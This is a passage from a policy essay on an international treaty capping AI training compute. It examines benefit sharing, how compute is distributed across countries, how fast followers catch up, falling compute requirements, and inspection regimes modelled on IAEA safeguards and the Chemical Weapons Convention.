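Stauffacher expects a binding treaty on extreme risks to win broad acceptance only if the countries that hold the technology also share it. Otherwise they would appear to be "pulling up the ladder" behind them. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning, because its promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology is widely seen in the Global South as poorly kept. He argues that an AI treaty would need to provide real, funded and early access to the technology.

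The cheapest way to do this is to help countries adapt existing open models to their own languages, laws, farming and health services. Stauffacher thinks this would deliver most of the development benefits at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. He also proposes that development banks fund open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, for which two Swiss universities publicly released the weights, data and training method. Several leading Chinese models also have open weights.

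Countries could also share computing power. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests "compute coalitions", in which interested states pool hardware and expertise to depend less on the AI superpowers. It cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Stauffacher also wants regional facilities, with shared governance like CERN's.

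But sharing chips conflicts with limiting training. A regional centre with 3,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days, so the chips offered as compensation for accepting a low cap would also let states break it. The centre could still operate under inspection, but its members would then get computing power on terms set by the treaty's agency. Sharing finished models would avoid this problem, but recipients would prefer open weights because nobody can withdraw them, and the supplier would then have no way to withdraw a model that a safety agency later found dangerous.

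Dependence on foreign computing also carries risks unrelated to the supplier's intentions. According to Stauffacher, attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused failures in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Cai and Guan recommend clauses in cooperation agreements to protect the receiving country from another kind of dependence, being locked in to one supplier.

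Even generous access may achieve little by itself, because donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers. Stauffacher therefore wants development banks to fund all of these together. This would cost much more than a promise to share software, and he does not estimate the total. The money would also come from the aid budgets that fund roads, schools and clinics, and a government might reasonably prefer to spend it on clinics.

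### Why leading states may refuse, and what poorer ones risk

The most obvious difficulty is that the United States currently rejects even equal rules. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then told the Security Council to share good practices instead of regulating AI globally (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). His administration is unlikely to accept extra inspectors and a larger bill. U.S. resistance to unequal duties also predates Trump. When the United States accepted the Rio Declaration in 1992, it stated that the principle of differentiated responsibilities created no legal obligation or liability for it and did not reduce the responsibilities of developing countries.

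Sharing benefits may also deter leading states. A commenter in the online discussion *international treaty for global compute caps* wondered whether even the loose promise on benefits in the Miotti and Wasil draft would make some countries less willing to agree. One comment is weak evidence, but a treaty with a fund and compulsory access would require far more of leading states than that draft does.

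Leading states would find some heavier duties easier to accept than others. An inspectorate would cost little compared with what American companies spend on data centres, and a state that feared its rival might gladly pay to have the rival inspected. Observing a cap before others do would be much harder, unless the United States and China began on the same day. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that development and security deserve equal importance, which sounds closer to the Global South's position than anything Kratsios said. However, a capacity test would place China among the states that pay, and accepting that is harder than supporting poorer countries' requests.

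Exemptions for developing countries could also attract the projects a treaty is meant to stop. Ullah and Sohail warn that companies already look for host countries with weak oversight, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. If Corland had a higher cap than Arland, an Arland company could build a data centre in Corland and train its next model there. Corland's government might welcome the investment, but the exemption would mostly benefit a foreign company. The same would happen if Corland's cap matched Arland's but took effect ten years later.

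The risk that companies will relocate is a strong argument against giving poorer states a looser cap, but not against charging them lower dues. A company gains nothing from moving to a country with low dues if the same training limit applies there. The argument has some force against lighter inspection, but drafters can address this by basing inspections on a site's size rather than its country.

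The last reply is that a catastrophe would hurt poor countries too. Stauffacher argues that a country gives up no meaningful part of its development by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. This argument holds if the cap stops only catastrophic systems. If the cap also stops systems that would have improved medicine or harvests, a poor country could lose those benefits, and the delay would hurt it more than it would hurt a rich country. Its government would have to weigh that loss against a risk whose size experts dispute.

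A shared danger is a good reason for a common cap, but it does not settle who should pay for inspections. Because a catastrophe would harm the leading states too, they have a reason to pay if other states would not join otherwise. Dar also based his demand for a vote on the premise that the danger is shared.

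## Whether limiting a few compute-rich states is enough

Proposals that single out the leading states, whether for privileges or for heavier burdens, assume that only a few countries could build dangerous AI. If so, a treaty between the United States and China would remove most of the danger, and the terms offered to Peru or Latvia would hardly matter. The evidence supports this assumption for the largest models of 2026. The evidence is weaker for the much smaller training runs that the strictest drafts would ban, and it weakens further as developers learn to do more with less compute.

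### Where the chips are

The newest figures by country come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data, and reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries.

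An earlier project, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled a database of individual clusters instead. From this, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China at 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once leading supercomputing countries, had only marginal shares. Because the two methods differ so much, the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China lost ground.

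The Chinese figures are the least reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and the country discloses little. Customs records are also inconsistent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million in October 2026, including chips rented abroad. Rapid growth may explain part of the difference. Even so,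 inspectors starting work in China would not know to within a million H100-equivalents how much smuggled hardware to look for.

A small share of the world's chips can still be a lot of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of them are outside the United States and China, other countries have about three million. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's agreement, takes about 290 H100s running for 100 days. Even if the three million estimate were ten times too high, these countries would have enough chips for about a thousand such runs at once.

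Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as many chips, which far fewer governments could obtain. Whether limiting a few states is enough therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because of this uncertainty, which greatly increased the number of countries their agreement has to cover.

### Location, ownership and use

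The company that owns a chip, or the one that uses it, may be based in a different country from the chip itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This gives the US government some influence over data centres outside its territory. But owners often rent out their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

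Training is more concentrated than the location or ownership of compute. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in an Epoch database and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. This is the best evidence for focusing on two states, since frontier training takes experienced engineers and a lot of money as well as chips. But it doesn't show which other states could train such models.

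The three measures can give very different results, as they do for Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, most of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. Of the compute they can use to train their most advanced models, about a third is rented this way, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed these chips, Malaysia hosts them and Chinese developers use them. A treaty that assigned duties by where chips are located would put Malaysia among the important states, while one that assigned duties by who uses them would count the same chips as China's.

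Under MIRI's agreement, each member registers the clusters on its own territory. If the United States and China were the only members, nobody would have to register the clusters in Johor, Malaysia. The two governments would need to get Malaysia to join or hold their own companies responsible for what they do abroad.

The United States has taken a step in the second direction. Since November 2026 it has required a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. This would not be a substitute for a low cap, because a Chinese company could exceed MIRI's cap with a cluster too small to need a licence. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. As first issued, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips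 in Virginia, for example.

### States that matter through the supply chain

Some countries that have few AI chips could still determine whether a treaty works, because nobody can make advanced chips without those countries' suppliers. In a post on the objection that other countries would carry on after a halt, the MIRI Technical Governance Team names Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all AI chips in a couple of plants, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

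China's difficulties show how hard it is to replace these suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, the figure could be around 1% by 2028. If China struggles this much, Brazil or Turkey could hardly build its own chip industry in secret.

The strongest argument for a small coalition is that, if it included the United States, China and the main suppliers, it could cut off the rest of the world's access to new chips. The MIRI team adds that the stock outside the coalition would gradually shrink as chips wore out. But that stock would start at perhaps three million H100-equivalents, and chips too old to compete commercially could still do a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A cutoff would therefore do more to stop a state that wants to build a large frontier programme than one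 that needs only a few hundred chips.

The coalition would also have to act before the hardware spread further. Sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a country whose share of the market stays constant buys about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, if developers build most of what they have announced. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have a share of around 11%, larger than Europe's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition slow construction in the United States while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

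### How far behind the others are

A treaty that binds only the leading states works only until the next developer catches up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the gap could reach nine months.

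Bloomberg Intelligence came to a different view in October. It found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best US model on LiveBench, a set of test questions, down from 15% earlier in the year, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports. But this gap doesn't show how far behind the Chinese model was in time. The two models scored 81.1 and 83.4, and near the top of a test even a much better model can gain only a few points. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese.

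These estimates mean that the United States could not halt alone for long. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if it did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should therefore make the lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

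Open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones by a similar amount, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. CAISI judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open model when it came out, but still behind the American frontier (CAISI (2026)). About a month later, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never took full control of a target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

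Once a developer publishes an open model, any state with enough chips to run it can use it, even if that state could never have trained it. Unless the treaty also stops publication, having training concentrated in a few states protects the world from a given capability only for about as long as open models take to match it. A halt that included China would cut off one of the main sources of new open models, which is another reason to include China from the start.

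The states after China are further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would hold for a couple of years. They base this on a 2025 comparison of models by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The estimate is much rougher than the one that puts China seven or eight months behind, partly because so few other countries have trained comparable models. They also note that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

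The followers' lag could also change once the leaders stopped. Some of the leaders' researchers might move to countries outside the treaty, and the MIRI team worries that even a few could make a large difference. Data centres can also be built quickly. Finke gives about four months for the fastest one completed so far and 12 for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site. On the other hand, followers now learn a great deal from leaders. China's lag is small even though the United States has about 16 times as much training compute. The Institute for Progress attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower could use existing models to reach today's frontier, but would then have no stronger model to copy. Catching up might take two years, and going further might take considerably longer.

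### When the same capability takes less compute

How long it is enough to bind the leaders also depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which is threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The time it takes for the requirement to fall from one amount to another is:

years = log(starting compute ÷ final compute) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a capability takes 10^24 FLOP on the day a treaty begins. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, in log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years. If it fell sixfold a year, the same drop would take about 2.6 years. The table gives the approximate number of H100s needed to finish the run in 100 days.

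| Years after the start | Compute at a threefold fall | H100s | Compute at a sixfold fall | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 10^24 FLOP | 290 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 96 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 48 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 32 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 11 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4 | 7.7 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |

MIRI's agreement requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. After 2.6 to 4.2 years, anyone with about three H100s could therefore develop a capability that the treaty banned at the start, without notifying an inspector. At the frontier, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP and 29,000 H100s would take 290 H100s after 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate. Many more states could then build it without buying more chips.

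Belfield expects the cost of frontier training to rise until almost nobody can afford it. He is describing the cost of staying ahead, which can rise even as the cost of matching an older model falls. A treaty meant to preserve one country's lead can therefore concentrate on the most expensive runs, but one meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to cover less expensive runs as the cost of reaching that capability falls. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread a training run over distant sites.

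A regulator could keep lowering the compute cap in response, but it would eventually have to monitor clusters of a few chips. The research restrictions in MIRI's agreement are meant to stop the amount of compute needed from falling. They forbid members and their citizens to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, so an American researcher could not continue it in Dubai. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside state to hire.

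A ban on research depends on wide membership even more than a cap on compute does. A chip in Johor can do only one job at a time, and its supplier can refuse to sell another. But once a researcher in any country publishes a better training method, everyone can use it on the chips they already have. If India or France stayed outside the treaty, its universities could train no large models and still, by continuing to publish, reduce the compute needed to train one anywhere in the world.

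The speed of this change is very uncertain. The threefold estimate comes from years when rich companies ran huge numbers of experiments. A halt would end many of those, and the MIRI team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. At 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take more than 11 years. But progress could speed up if AI systems took over more of the research, a possibility Scher and colleagues take seriously.

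Individual examples aren't enough to determine the rate. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers selected and cleaned the training data better. But those benchmarks don't cover every capability, and a model's size is only one factor in how much compute its training takes. A drafter would be unwise to assume a slow rate, because the treaty would fail early if that assumption was wrong.

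### Two states first, or everyone at once

Advocates of a halt agree that it must eventually cover the world but disagree on whether it can begin with two states. The MIRI team argues that partial adoption is good enough to start with, because the coalition would bring other states in through inducements and penalties, including a ban on importing outsiders' AI services. The team concedes that a pause without global coverage "cannot fully eliminate the risk".

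A treaty that began with two states would prevent the most advanced training almost at once, but its members would have to rush to bring in other states before those states caught up. Companies in non-member states could undercut those in member states and would lobby their governments to stay out. A member could secretly move its research to a non-member. If a non-member seemed close to superintelligence and the members couldn't be sure of stopping it, they might resume their own programmes.

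The alternative is a treaty that takes effect only when every state has joined, as PauseAI's 2024 proposal suggests with its call for all UN members to sign. No government would have to stop while another continued, and developers could not move to a state outside the treaty. However, any government could delay the start by refusing to ratify, or demand major concessions for agreeing. Frontier training would continue during the delay, and compute requirements would keep falling. If they fell threefold each year, a run that needed 290 H100s when negotiations began would need about four after four years.

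A treaty could instead wait for the states that matter most. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, which would cover the two leading states, the Netherlands and most of Europe's computing capacity. This group would leave out Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and the Gulf states, which include some of the main chip suppliers and fastest-growing hosts. A better list would name the states in the supply chain and those with large clusters, rather than rely on an existing alliance. It would still have to grow as the compute requirement fell, eventually including countries whose few clusters had seemed too small to matter.

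Finke also thinks that if an outsider looked likely to overtake the original members, they might try to leave under the Vienna Convention rule that sometimes excuses states from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. But that rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and this one is easy to foresee. An explicit withdrawal clause would be safer. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how fast a rival could build a data centre. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, which would do more to keep members in the coalition but could leave a departing member well behind its rival.

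## What the same limits and inspections demand of large and small states

A treaty that eventually covers most of the world has to work in countries with a million AI chips and in countries with a few dozen. If all of them accept the same cap on training and the same duty to admit inspectors, the level of the cap determines which countries have to change what they do, and the number and size of each country's computing clusters determine how much inspection it faces.

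### Which states a cap restrains

The table compares three clusters, with 100, 5,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. A well-equipped university laboratory might own the smallest, a national research centre the middle one and a leading AI company the largest. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The table's figures are calculated from that speed and their price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

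| Cluster | Price of the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | $3 million | 117 days | 32 years | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5,000 H100s | $156 million | 2.3 days | 234 days | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | $3.1 billion | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

These are minimum times. At the slower rate assumed in the earlier figure of 290 H100s for 100 days, each run would take two and a half times as long, and engineers would struggle to divide such a short run among 100,000 chips. But the clusters differ so much in size that a slower rate would hardly change the comparison.

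A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not constrain the university, which would need 32 years to exceed it. The national centre could exceed it in 234 days, but only by giving its whole cluster to one model. In practice the cap would restrain only the largest holders. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the national centre on the third day of a run, and it would stop the university too if it trained one model for four months.

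Later revisions can restrain countries that the original cap did not affect. If the treaty's agency lowered the cap to 10^23 FLOP, the university would reach it in 12 days. A government might therefore sign because the cap doesn't affect it, then find a few years later that a lower cap does, even though the country has bought no more chips.

The cap is formally equal because the same sentence in the treaty applies to all three owners. Whether it is equal in practice depends on the measure. The company gives up by far the most computation, but both it and the national centre lose nearly all of theirs. A run of 10^24 FLOP is about 0.1% of what the company's 100,000 chips could do in 100 days and 2.3% of what the centre's 5,000 could do, while the third owner's 100 chips could not quite complete it in that time. The three are almost equal in the largest model each may still train.

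Even then, the company can train many more models. A compute cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so in 100 days the company could complete about 855 runs of 10^24 FLOP while the university was still on its first. MIRI's definition of a training run partly prevents this, because it counts a large search for the best training settings as a single run. But a company that trained separate models for law, chemistry and logistics would presumably get a full allowance for each, though MIRI's agreement requires approval for runs of that size.

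### What each state gives up and keeps

The leading states would have to stop the most activity, but under MIRI's agreement their companies would keep their data centres, their existing models and the income from those models. They would not have to share the models either, since Article XIII gives members no access to models they did not train unless the owner allows it.

Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as precedents for a cap below the level that some parties have already reached. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. These precedents support the low cap, but they went further than MIRI's agreement, which would not require any company to delete an existing model. Scher and colleagues also cite a closer precedent, the 1974 Threshold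 Test Ban Treaty, which stopped the two superpowers from testing nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground but let them keep the weapons they had already tested.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would take away more, but its ban on existing models above the cap would also shut down systems that businesses and public services in every country use.

Countries in the middle might have the strongest complaint. A national centre with 5,000 chips could train a model with 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than ten times DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24. Under a 10^24 cap, it could not train that model and would have no earlier frontier model to fall back on. It could still use its $156 million worth of chips to run other people's open models.

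A higher cap would affect these countries quite differently. Without a treaty, the company's largest 100-day run would be 20 times the size of the national centre's. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP it would be only 2.3 times as large, so the national centre could come much closer to the leader. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would make the largest new models equal in size but would prevent the centre from matching the older, larger models the company kept. A country that wants to catch up should therefore prefer the high cap, and one that mainly fears losing control of AI should prefer the low one, though some governments will want both to catch up and to keep AI under control.

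Catching up in chipmaking would be hard too. Under MIRI's agreement, members could usually buy AI chips from each other, but they would need the consensus of the Executive Council to transfer chipmaking equipment, even to another member. The Council could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips to replacements and a modest expansion. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from building a chip industry inside the treaty and then leaving. As a side effect, today's distribution of chips, which heavily favours the United States, could last as long as the halt.

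In return, a country might avoid an expensive race. If nobody may train a larger model, a government loses little by not buying the next 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that states pool resources early in an agreement, so that each can benefit from AI without paying for a fully independent programme. How much a country saves depends on what it would otherwise have spent. France or the United Arab Emirates might save billions of dollars, but a country that could never have afforded to compete would save nothing.

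Much of the competition in AI would continue under MIRI's agreement, which does not limit how many copies of an existing model a company runs or how much computing it uses for each answer. Models that reason at length before they answer can do better with more computing, so a state with 100,000 chips could get more out of the same open model than a state with 100. Prompting falls outside the definition of training methods because it does not change a model's parameters, and Scher and colleagues accept that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. Armed forces could keep using the AI they have. A cap on new training would thus slow the growth of differences in what models can do, but countries would still differ in how much use they can make of them.

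### Moving small clusters and leaving large ones

MIRI's rule that clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities also applies to everyone, but it would disrupt the owners of small clusters more. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually comply by adding cameras, seals and other security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft does not settle what happens to clusters between those sizes, such as the national centre's 5,000 chips, though they could presumably stay where they are if inspectors could secure them.

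Scher and colleagues don't consider moving chips to a larger, monitored facility especially burdensome, because many organisations already rent computing from distant data centres. This is reasonable for a university in California, but a country whose largest cluster has 100 chips has no larger facility to move them to. Its government would have to build one or send the chips abroad, where another state could cut off access. The draft suggests that governments might buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity in a monitored facility, but it doesn't specify who would help a government that can't afford either.

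Large sites would come under monitoring first. Under the timetable in Appendix D of the draft, authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth and the rest within two years. This conflicts with Article V, which sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters. The longer timetable seems more realistic, because satellites can pick out a site with 10,000 chips by its size, heat and power supply, but finding 50 chips in an office building takes sales records, interviews and police work. A country with only small clusters would therefore have to carry out the slowest kind of search, often with the fewest people.

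### Matching inspections to a state's activity

How often inspectors need to check a cluster depends on how fast it could break the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 chips could break it in about three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. A run on 100 chips would take 117 days, so a visit every three months could in principle catch it before it finished. Sixteen chips would need two years, so a yearly visit might be enough. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could ignore the 100-chip cluster. A lower cap therefore restricts more countries and requires inspections in more of them.

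MIRI's agreement is stricter than this calculation requires, because it provides for continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, even one with 17 chips. Scher and colleagues have some reason for this, since in a week 16 chips can reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval, and an owner could add more chips between visits. But the agreement lets its Technical Body vary the methods between sites, and a former frontier training centre would probably face closer monitoring than a weather-forecasting cluster.

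The same clause allows less physical access at sites that matter for national security, such as military data centres, with more automated monitoring instead. Any member could ask for this, but the leading states would probably have the most such sites. Scher and colleagues concede that different procedures could make the agreement less viable if governments saw them as unfair. The leading states would face a heavier burden if inspections were based on the risk of illegal training, and a lighter one if they were based on military sensitivity.

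The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long applied the same duty to very different countries. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and lets inspectors check them. These agreements follow a common model, but a country with a dozen reactors has far more to account for than one with a little uranium in a laboratory. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

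Inspections can also become lighter as the agency learns more about a country. A state can accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, after which it usually needs fewer routine inspections there. It reached this conclusion for 75 states in 2024. An AI agency could similarly offer fewer visits to governments that open their import records and electricity data.

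### Small quantities protocols

Countries with little or no nuclear material can ask for a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules in their safeguards agreement. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) explains that a state qualifies if its material stays within the limits in paragraph 37 of the model agreement, which include one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol is open to any non-nuclear-weapon state that meets this test, so it tiers inspections by how much material a state has and leaves the ban on nuclear weapons unchanged.

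*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the original 1974 version of the small quantities protocol suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked it. The IAEA therefore had no way to verify that a state qualified, and it granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

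In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text. The revised protocol restores the requirement to submit an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. It also requires a state to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state that has or plans such a facility cannot use the protocol.

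The Board could not impose the revised text, because each state had to agree to the change. By September 2023 the revised text was in force for 78 countries, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). But at the end of 2024, almost 20 years after the Board's decision, 15 states still had the original text. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether these states keep their commitments. The EU raised the problem again in a statement on the agency's 2025 results, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

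Saudi Arabia shows why the flaw matters. It kept an original protocol while it planned a nuclear energy programme, announced only in September 2023 that it would give the protocol up, and did so in 2024. The time between a state's letter and the rescission that followed has varied widely elsewhere. It was 11 days for the United Arab Emirates and more than five years for Ghana, according to the dates in IAEA (2023).

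For nuclear material, a delay of a year or two may be tolerable because a reactor takes years to build, but an AI data centre can take as little as four months. An AI treaty that copied the protocols would therefore need to end a country's lighter treatment automatically when the country passed the threshold. It would also need to let the agency change the terms for all countries without each government having to sign again.

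### Voluntary offers and chemical plants

The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards, but they have voluntarily offered to let the IAEA inspect facilities that it selects from a list each state provides. For 2024, the agency could conclude only that material at the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the states' agreements with it allow. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the IAEA does not have access to all of these states' nuclear facilities.

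Letting the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to open to inspectors makes some sense under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets them have weapons, so inspectors who counted every gram of American plutonium would not find a violation. Under a cap on AI training, however, voluntary offers would keep inspectors out of the places where a breach is most likely. If the United States opened 20 data centres and kept the rest closed, China would learn only that no illegal training took place in those 20. A treaty with the same cap for everyone therefore needs compulsory inspections in the leading states, even if inspections elsewhere are lighter.

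The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a lower threshold for declaring a site than for admitting routine inspectors. Its Schedule 3 covers industrial chemicals, such as phosgene, that also have a history as weapons or can help to make them. Under the convention's Verification Annex, a state must declare any site where a plant makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, but routine inspections start only above 200 tonnes. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. For thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas, they are one tonne for declarations and ten for inspections.

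A compute treaty could likewise require states to declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents but station inspectors only at sites with more than 1,000, and check the sites in between through visits and records. MIRI's draft sets both thresholds at 16. Separate thresholds would save a great deal of work in small countries, but 900 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, so inspectors would have to visit such a site often or its records would have to be very hard to fake.

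The convention also limits how many inspections of ordinary chemical sites a state has to accept each year. For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical producers together, the limit is three plus 5% of the state's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 20 sites can receive four inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of them. A state with 1,000 sites can receive 20, enough to cover 2%, so each of its plants is much less likely to be inspected.

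MIRI's limit on challenge inspections has a similar effect because every member has the same limit of 20 a year. Inspectors could visit every data centre twice a year in a country with ten, but only 1% of them in a country with 2,000. A limit that rose in proportion to the number of sites would be fairer to small countries and allow more inspections where most of the chips are.

### A light regime for a state with no declared cluster

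Corland, the invented state with 200 AI chips, shows how lighter inspections might work. If it kept its chips in separate sets of 16 or fewer, it would have no cluster to declare under MIRI's agreement, but it would still have to obey the cap. Together, its chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days.

Under a regime based on the revised nuclear protocol, Corland would report how many AI chips it had and who owned them, even if it had none. It would tell the agency about a new data centre when it approved the project, not when the building opened. Inspectors would rarely visit but could come at any time. The agency would also compare Corland's report with chip suppliers' sales records, which would cost little because there are so few suppliers.

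Any of several clearly defined events should then move Corland to full inspection. One is a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents at one site. Another is a national total above, say, 500, because that many chips could reach the cap in 23 days if someone brought them together. The others are approval of a data centre large enough to hold a covered cluster, a refused visit, and a shortfall in Corland's report compared with the suppliers' records. These figures are only examples, but the treaty would need to set some, or governments would argue about each case while the chips were running.

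The main danger is that somebody hides chips in a country that inspectors rarely visit. A Chinese or American developer that wanted to evade monitoring at home could ship chips to a friendly state with light checks, much as Chinese companies already rent computing in Malaysia. Light checks on small countries could therefore help the leading states cheat.

Scattered chips present a related problem. MIRI's agreement lets owners keep sets of fewer than 16 chips outside declared facilities, provided they do not network them, combine them or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. A hundred sets of 15 would each fall below the limit, but if connected they would form a cluster of 1,500 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. The agreement asks members to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and detect such clusters, but a country with a small customs service may be able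 to do little of this.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Clusters of about 1,000 are the most worrying, because they could exceed the cap in 12 days while using only about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which few national grid operators would notice.

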